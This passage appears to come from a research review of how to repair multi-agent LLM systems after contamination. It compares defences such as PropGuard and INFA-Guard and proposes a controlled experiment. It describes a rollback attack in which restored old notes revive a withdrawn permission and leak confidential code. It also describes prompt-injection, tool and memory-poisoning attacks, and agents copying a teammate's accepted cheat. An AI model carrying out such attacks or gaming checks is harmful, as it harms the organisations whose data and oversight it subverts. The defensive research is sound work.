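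Restoring an old copy can also bring back permissions that someone has since withdrawn. In a test reported in *ElephantAgent*, an agent's notes first approved an outside company for reviewing code, and a later version withdrew the approval for confidential work. When an attacker restored the older notes, the unprotected agent sent confidential code to the company in all ten trials. Five other defences each failed in at least seven of ten trials. The old notes were genuine, so they passed checks on their content or signature, and the attack also reverted any reference copy stored beside them.

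ElephantAgent stopped all ten attempts by keeping a fingerprint of the latest approved state on other machines. A repair can accidentally cause the same problem. After restoring an old copy, the company should revoke again every permission withdrawn since that copy was made, before it lets the agent work.

### When other organisations hold part of the chain

The laptop supplier may have agents of its own. By the time the company finds the error, one of them may have reserved forty laptops and another may have ordered more from the manufacturer. The company can't replay these agents or see what they did, so its dependency graph ends with the order it sent.

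It can send a correction and ask the supplier to repair its own side, as Aire does for web services. This works only if the supplier kept good enough records, believes the correction is genuine and is willing to act on it. The supplier might reasonably refuse, because it accepted the order in good faith and cancelling would cost it money. Better repair software can't resolve that dispute, because who pays depends on the contract.

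The company can at least make corrections easier to act on by numbering each outgoing message and recording who received it. When it sends a correction, it can then cite the message it is withdrawing, state what replaces it and ask the recipient to confirm. Until the supplier confirms, the company should assume that later messages from the supplier may be based on the error. Suppose the supplier offered a discount for buying 40 laptops. The supplier made that offer in response to the contaminated order, so it isn't independent evidence, even though it came from outside the company. A replay that applied the discount to 33 laptops would introduce a new mistake.

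Human decisions are even harder to replay. A language model could predict what the manager who approved all forty laptops would have said about the corrected report, but that prediction wouldn't count as the manager's approval. The replay should stop there so the manager can decide again.

Asking again doesn't put the manager back in the earlier situation, though. The manager may already have promised laptops to forty employees, and may now prefer finding another $8,000 to disappointing them. That could be sensible, but a manager who had seen the right price from the start wouldn't have had to make that choice.

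## What the comparisons between repairs show

Yan and colleagues introduced PropGuard in the broadest test of source repair so far. They ran GPT-4o-mini agents for three rounds in chains, trees, stars and random graphs, under five kinds of attack. Three used prompt injection, on commonsense questions, exam questions from many subjects and competition mathematics. The other two targeted the agents' tools and memories. They compared PropGuard with seven other methods: INFA-Guard, G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN, Challenger, Inspector, the Kick version of AgentXposed, and AgentSafe, which uses permissions to limit the messages and memories each agent can read.

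### PropGuard's results

These are the results on the random graph, in percent:

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, INFA-Guard | ASR, PropGuard | MDSR, no defence | MDSR, INFA-Guard | MDSR, PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (commonsense) | 44.7 | 28.7 | 18.3 | 55.0 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Prompt (exam questions) | 44.3 | 17.7 | 12.3 | 56.7 | 81.7 | 88.3 |
| Prompt (mathematics) | 26.7 | 21.7 | 6.0 | 71.7 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
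| Tool | 48.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 51.7 | 85.0 | 96.7 |
| Memory | 45.7 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 53.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |

PropGuard had the lowest ASR in all 20 combinations of graph and attack. It also had the highest MDSR in all but two, where G-Safeguard tied with it and AgentSafe beat it by 1.7 points. Its MDSR was 1.7 to 18.3 points higher than INFA-Guard's.

The lead was largest in mathematics, where the rival methods Challenger, Inspector and AgentXposed raised ASR above the undefended rate in every graph shape. On the random graph, they raised it from 26.7% to between 36.3% and 41.3%. When Zhou and colleagues tested Challenger and Inspector on easier, school-level problems, both lowered ASR for GPT-4o-mini agents but raised it for Qwen3-235B agents. Whether these two methods help with mathematics therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the problems.

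Yan and colleagues also tested four guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe text. These examine an agent's current message or state without tracing where the content came from. Averaging the five attacks on the random graph gives:

| Defence | Average ASR (%) | Average MDSR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 57.7 |
| LlamaGuard | 37.0 | 63.3 |
| WildGuard | 32.0 | 67.7 |
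| ThinkGuard | 27.6 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 20.9 | 81.0 |
| INFA-Guard | 19.6 | 81.0 |
| PropGuard | 10.3 | 91.3 |

Qwen3Guard matched INFA-Guard's average MDSR without using the communication graph. It did better than INFA-Guard on commonsense questions and mathematics, and worse on the other three attacks.

PropGuard took longer per task than the lightweight graph-based defences, though Yan and colleagues call its overhead moderate. Training its inspector also took about ten hours on eight H100 GPUs. Running time doesn't fully measure the computation used, because model calls can run in parallel. In the light-fixtures case, PropGuard diagnosed 20 states and regenerated 16. If each diagnosis and regeneration took one call, that makes 36 calls, plus those made by the inspector, whereas the original discussion had only 24 responses. Starting over with clean memories might have taken less computation,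 but someone would first have had to identify which memories to clean.

### How much 60 tasks can show

Each MDSR in these results probably covers 60 tasks, because every value matches a whole number of sixtieths (83.3% is 50/60 and 71.7% is 43/60). Nearly all the ASR values match multiples of 1/300, which would fit five scored agents per task. The worked cases have eight agents, three of them attackers, so ASR may count only the five honest ones.

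On commonsense questions, PropGuard's lead of 11.7 points over INFA-Guard is therefore a lead of seven tasks. If the two methods had faced separate samples of 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.833 × 0.167/60 + 0.717 × 0.283/60) ≈ 0.075

The 95% interval would run from about −3 to 26 points, so this result alone wouldn't rule out equal performance.

Because both methods faced the same tasks, a sharper test is to count the tasks where one succeeded and the other failed. If PropGuard alone succeeded on seven tasks and INFA-Guard alone on none, an imbalance that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The figure is about 7% for a split of nine to two and 14% for twelve to five. Yan and colleagues report only totals, so any of these splits is possible.

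The full set of results is more convincing. Over the 20 combinations, PropGuard succeeded on about 1,084 of 1,200 tasks and INFA-Guard on 976. The same questions may recur in different graph shapes, so these aren't 1,200 independent trials. But PropGuard led in all 20 combinations, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What explains the lead

PropGuard outperformed INFA-Guard, which corrects infected agents individually, but INFA-Guard also uses a different detector and replaces the attackers. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that source repair beats individual correction. Yan and colleagues argue that source repair should work better because a corrected source stops feeding errors to later work, but they never combined PropGuard's search with individual correction. Their ablation, a test that changes one component at a time, replaced source repair with pruning.

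The ablation suggests that much of the lead comes from PropGuard's search. Even with pruning, PropGuard's MDSR was within five points of INFA-Guard's under all three attacks in the ablation, although INFA-Guard used its full repair. If rewriting replies works better than pruning, adding INFA-Guard's rewriting to PropGuard's search might close much of the gap.

### Why two tests of INFA-Guard disagree

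INFA-Guard did much better in the paper that introduced it. Both tests below used tool attacks on random graphs of GPT-4o-mini agents, and both give ASR after three rounds, in percent:

| Defence | Zhou and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 48.3 |
| Challenger | 27.7 | 35.0 |
| Inspector | 24.3 | 13.3 |
| G-Safeguard | 13.1 | 25.3 |
| AgentSafe | 12.0 | 25.0 |
| INFA-Guard | 2.1 | 17.7 |
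| PropGuard | not tested | 7.3 |

INFA-Guard's 2.1% and PropGuard's 7.3% come from different tests, so they don't show which method is better, even though INFA-Guard's figure is lower and came against a more successful attack. G-Safeguard and AgentSafe also did worse in PropGuard's test than in INFA-Guard's, which suggests that the set-up differed, although Yan and colleagues say they followed INFA-Guard's protocol.

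One likely cause is when the defence was applied. Zhou and colleagues applied INFA-Guard after every round, and ASR fell from 6.2% to 3.1% and then 2.1%. Without a defence, it rose from 37.5% to 55.8% and then 67.5%. Yan and colleagues say they measured results after completing three rounds and applying the defence. If INFA-Guard acted only at that point, it could not have stopped the early spread. Acting late would hurt PropGuard much less because it can redo the first round.

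That explanation is uncertain, because Yan and colleagues also say they used each other defence's official settings where available, which for INFA-Guard would mean acting after every round. INFA-Guard may also have run on different models in the two tests. Zhou and colleagues gave every defence GPT-4o. In the second test, PropGuard's diagnosis and repair ran on GPT-4o-mini, but it isn't clear which model INFA-Guard's editor used.

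Such differences are common when researchers rebuild a rival's method. In the tests in *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), for instance, INFA-Guard ran through an adapter that did not reproduce all of INFA-Guard's components. The paper therefore limits its conclusions to the memory settings it tested and the information each defence could access.

### Whether repair beats running again

Neither PropGuard's nor INFA-Guard's tests included a plain rerun, so they can't rule out that some repairs succeeded because the agents got another try. *Repair or Resample?* examines this possibility for ordinary failures, with no planted contamination. It ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), using DeepSeek V4 Flash. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed.

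The replay system SymTrace uses recorded results up to the step chosen for repair, then runs the agents live. In replays without a repair, the same failure returned in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for complete reruns.

They then compared six ways of fixing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3 |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7 |
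| Rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.7 |
| Rerun after self-reflection | 3 | 4.3 |
| Plain rerun | 3 | 6.9 |
| Intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.2 |

The software finds the suspicious step by checking for four kinds of symptom: breaking a task constraint, repeating work without progress, continuing past an unresolved error, and acting against a stated plan. A language model then confirms or rejects each symptom. The system restarts from the first step that scores highly enough and gives the agent the symptoms and the evidence for them.

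The intervention and the plain reruns fixed largely different failures. The intervention alone fixed 94, and both methods fixed another 14. Reruns alone fixed 23, so another try evidently helps with some failures more than a diagnosis does. Using both methods would have repaired 131 of the 536 failures, or 24%.

The gap between 20.2% and 6.9% may overstate the benefit of repair. The rerun prompts told agents to return only a final answer and a short note about what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged them from looking for evidence. The number of model calls is also hard to compare, because the count for plain reruns seems incomplete. The paper records 1,328 calls for the intervention and 1,021 for the reruns, but three attempts at each of the 499 failures that reruns never fixed would already make 1,497 attempts. Random-step intervention is a better control because it used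 the same replay system and also had one attempt, although it received no evidence about what had gone wrong.

A rerun can produce the accepted answer without fixing what caused the original failure. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the pages it retrieved didn't contain the weather data. A rerun produced the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it relied on general historical patterns. The evaluator counted this as a success, although the agents still didn't have the weather data.

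Rerunning also had the advantage of using the benchmark's evaluator, since attempts stopped as soon as it accepted one. A company that got three different reports from three reruns would have to decide for itself which one to believe.

### Subtracting the effect of a second try

Several later studies give failed runs a placebo, a replay that changes nothing. *ReplayRCA* (2026) defines the effect of a repair as

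effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Each rate comes from five fresh continuations from the same step. If the repaired version succeeds in four of five and the unchanged version in two of five, the repair's estimated effect is the difference of 40 percentage points, not the repaired version's full 80% success rate.

*MASIF* (2026) is the closest late-2026 study to the comparison needed here. It examines implicit failures, which are faulty steps that can occur even in runs that end well. The researchers sampled 50 failed and 50 successful runs from each of seven combinations of multi-agent system and task. For each faulty step, they restored the system's state, then either kept the step as a placebo or replaced it with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correction rescued substantially more failed runs than the placebo in four of the seven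 combinations. In one of the other three, which involved a mathematics task, the placebo rescued 42.1% of failed runs and correction added no clear benefit.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) reports a similar result for single agents working from outdated observations. In 65 tasks, a refresh produced a net gain of nine successes over no recovery, and a refresh with its useful content removed still produced a gain of seven. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the interruption itself.

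For contamination, a suitable placebo would replay everything downstream of the source but leave the false content in place. It should do badly on the laptop task, because retrying can't change $900 to $1,200. It might do much better on the questions used to test PropGuard, since the agents may have learned the answers in training.

### Choosing the one agent to repair

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested whether repairing the origin of a problem works better than repairing the place where the damage looks worst. They built six kinds of workflow from Qwen2.5-14B agents and disabled one or two agents in each by replacing their role prompts, so that those agents returned only a placeholder. Each repair method could restore one original prompt, and then the whole workflow ran again.

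Their method, REPA, estimates how much of each agent's decline began with that agent:

r(v) = max(0, Δh(v) − Σ w(u,v)Δh(u))

Agent v's own share of its decline is Δh(v) − Σ w(u,v)Δh(u). Here Δh(v) is the decline in v's work compared with a healthy run, the sum covers the agents u that send v messages, and w(u,v) is the share of u's decline that normally carries over to v. Suppose S sends messages to A, S declines by 0.8, A declines by 0.9, and w(S,A) is 0.9. A's own share is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18, while S's is the full 0.8. REPA would repair S, although A declined more.

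Disabling agents reduced final accuracy from 32% in healthy workflows to about 17%. Repairing one agent chosen by REPA raised it to 31%. The other policies chose a random agent, the final agent or the agent with the largest visible decline, and none came as close to the healthy level. In a separate test with one disabled agent, REPA located that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing by visible decline.

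This result supports tracing damage to its origin, and all the policies had the same repair allowance. But a missing contribution is much easier to recognise than a plausible false one. REPA also needs a healthy run of the same task for comparison, which a company would rarely have, and if it had one, it could use that run's answer. Because every repair re-ran the whole workflow, the experiment can't show whether replaying only the downstream work would have been enough.

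A second experiment tested where to add evidence in workflows with no planted faults. Giving retrieved documents to one agent chosen by REPA used 55% to 60% of the tokens needed to give them to every agent. Accuracy was four points higher with the largest of three models, two points lower with another, and lower still with the third. If one well-placed correction can do nearly as much as correcting every agent, source repair saves tokens even before replay. The experiment only suggests this, because the documents were extra help rather than a repair.

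Yu and colleagues also measured how the damage from an error depends on where it enters. An error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error at one agent lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points. A test that contaminates one agent at a time may therefore miss the most damaging cases, such as a false entry in shared memory.

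### Tests with current models

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 but is still a common choice for this research. *SAIGuard* (2026), a defence published in June, used it as the default model. Results with newer models can be very different. In *ChannelGuard* (2026), undefended agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models, or on Llama, handled all 90 attacks safely. GPT-5 leaked nothing either, but the cloud provider's content filter blocked 54 of the 90 attacks. A defence tested on such agents could have an ASR of zero even if it did nothing.

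Current models can still need repair even if they resist these attacks. The agents in Vaid's experiments, most of which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, usually copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Comparisons of repairs should use contamination that still misleads current models, including honest mistakes and plausible claims that an agent can't check from memory.

The best repair may also depend on the model that carries it out. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) describes tests that held the failed runs and candidate repairs fixed and measured how much each repair helped each agent. Choosing a repair by how well it worked for a different agent gave worse results, even when that agent was a fine-tuned successor of the one being repaired. A repair method tuned on GPT-4o-mini agents may therefore need retesting after every model upgrade.

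### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared source repair with individual correction while holding everything else constant. The nearest direct comparisons of repairs mostly concern one agent. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored several methods on the same faulty memories, but their agent worked alone. In a separate study of the four-agent chain from Planner to Validator, Wang compared six single-agent controls with no control, in nine trials each. The best reduced the unwanted change in behaviour by 47%, and a hard reset reduced it by 33%. None of the six stopped contamination from passing along the chain, but a check on the messages between agents did.

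A decisive experiment would begin by saving several hundred contaminated multi-agent runs. It would then give an identical copy of each to every arm:

- Source repair with replay.
- Individual correction, without replay.
- Both, with source repair first and then an editor that checks the replayed work.
- Pruning the flagged agents.
- A plain rerun of the whole task.
- A placebo replay, with the contamination left in place.

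Existing studies already use parts of this design. *AgentRewind* started two recovery methods from identical copies of the same failed state and gave both the same record of the failure. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) compared replay methods that shared the same candidate steps and the same software for changing them.

A plain rerun is a weak baseline when a memory is poisoned, because it will read that memory again and probably fail. The experiment should also include a rerun that starts from cleaned sources. Comparing that rerun with source repair would show whether it is worth keeping the unaffected work instead of redoing everything.

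All the arms should use the same detector, and the experiment should run twice. The first run would use the detector's list of contaminated states, to show how the repairs perform in practice. The second would use the true list, which the researchers know because they planted the contamination, to show how the repairs would perform without tracing errors. Repairing some copies after each round and others only at the end would also help, since timing may explain INFA-Guard's conflicting results.

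Each arm of the proposed experiment should have the same total number of tokens for search, diagnosis, repair and replay. Reporting token use and performance separately isn't enough. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a method that performed 56% to 93% better than a simpler rival but used 14% to 39% more tokens, which doesn't show what the rival could have achieved with the extra tokens. An arm that finishes with tokens left could use them for another attempt, provided that it chooses between its answers without an answer key.

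The experiment should score three things:

- **Accuracy** is the share of tasks with a right final answer. It should include uncontaminated runs that the detector flagged by mistake, because a repair can spoil those.
- **Recurrence** should be measured by giving a fresh team the repaired memory and a related task.
- **Clean work kept** is the share of correct, uncontaminated work that is still correct and available after the repair.

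The last score must give no credit for contaminated work. *Airlock* (2026), which is about containing contamination while agents are running, shows why. In one simulated scenario, the system chose what to block by weighing the work each option would preserve. It let 13,556 wrong replies through when contaminated replies counted as preserved work. It let none through when they didn't count, and the agents still answered every request in 120 runs.

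*Airlock* also gives a reason to run the agents on real machines. Its simulator predicted that every run across 32 sites would be clean after the alarm. But on two real computers, none of the ten runs stayed clean, because the shared log took time to record what the agents had done.

After each repair, the researchers should check directly that no false content remains in the agents' messages, notes or memory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, similarly recommends that anyone proposing a defence state what it can still roll back or repair and how the system verifies that the repair worked.

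The experiment would need many more than 60 tasks. Suppose one repair succeeds 83% of the time and another 73%. Detecting that difference four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 265 runs per arm if each arm gets different runs. Giving every arm the same runs reduces this to about 155 if the two repairs have different outcomes on a fifth of them. Detecting a five-point difference would take roughly four times as many. The tasks should also include teams whose members do different jobs, as the laptop agents do.
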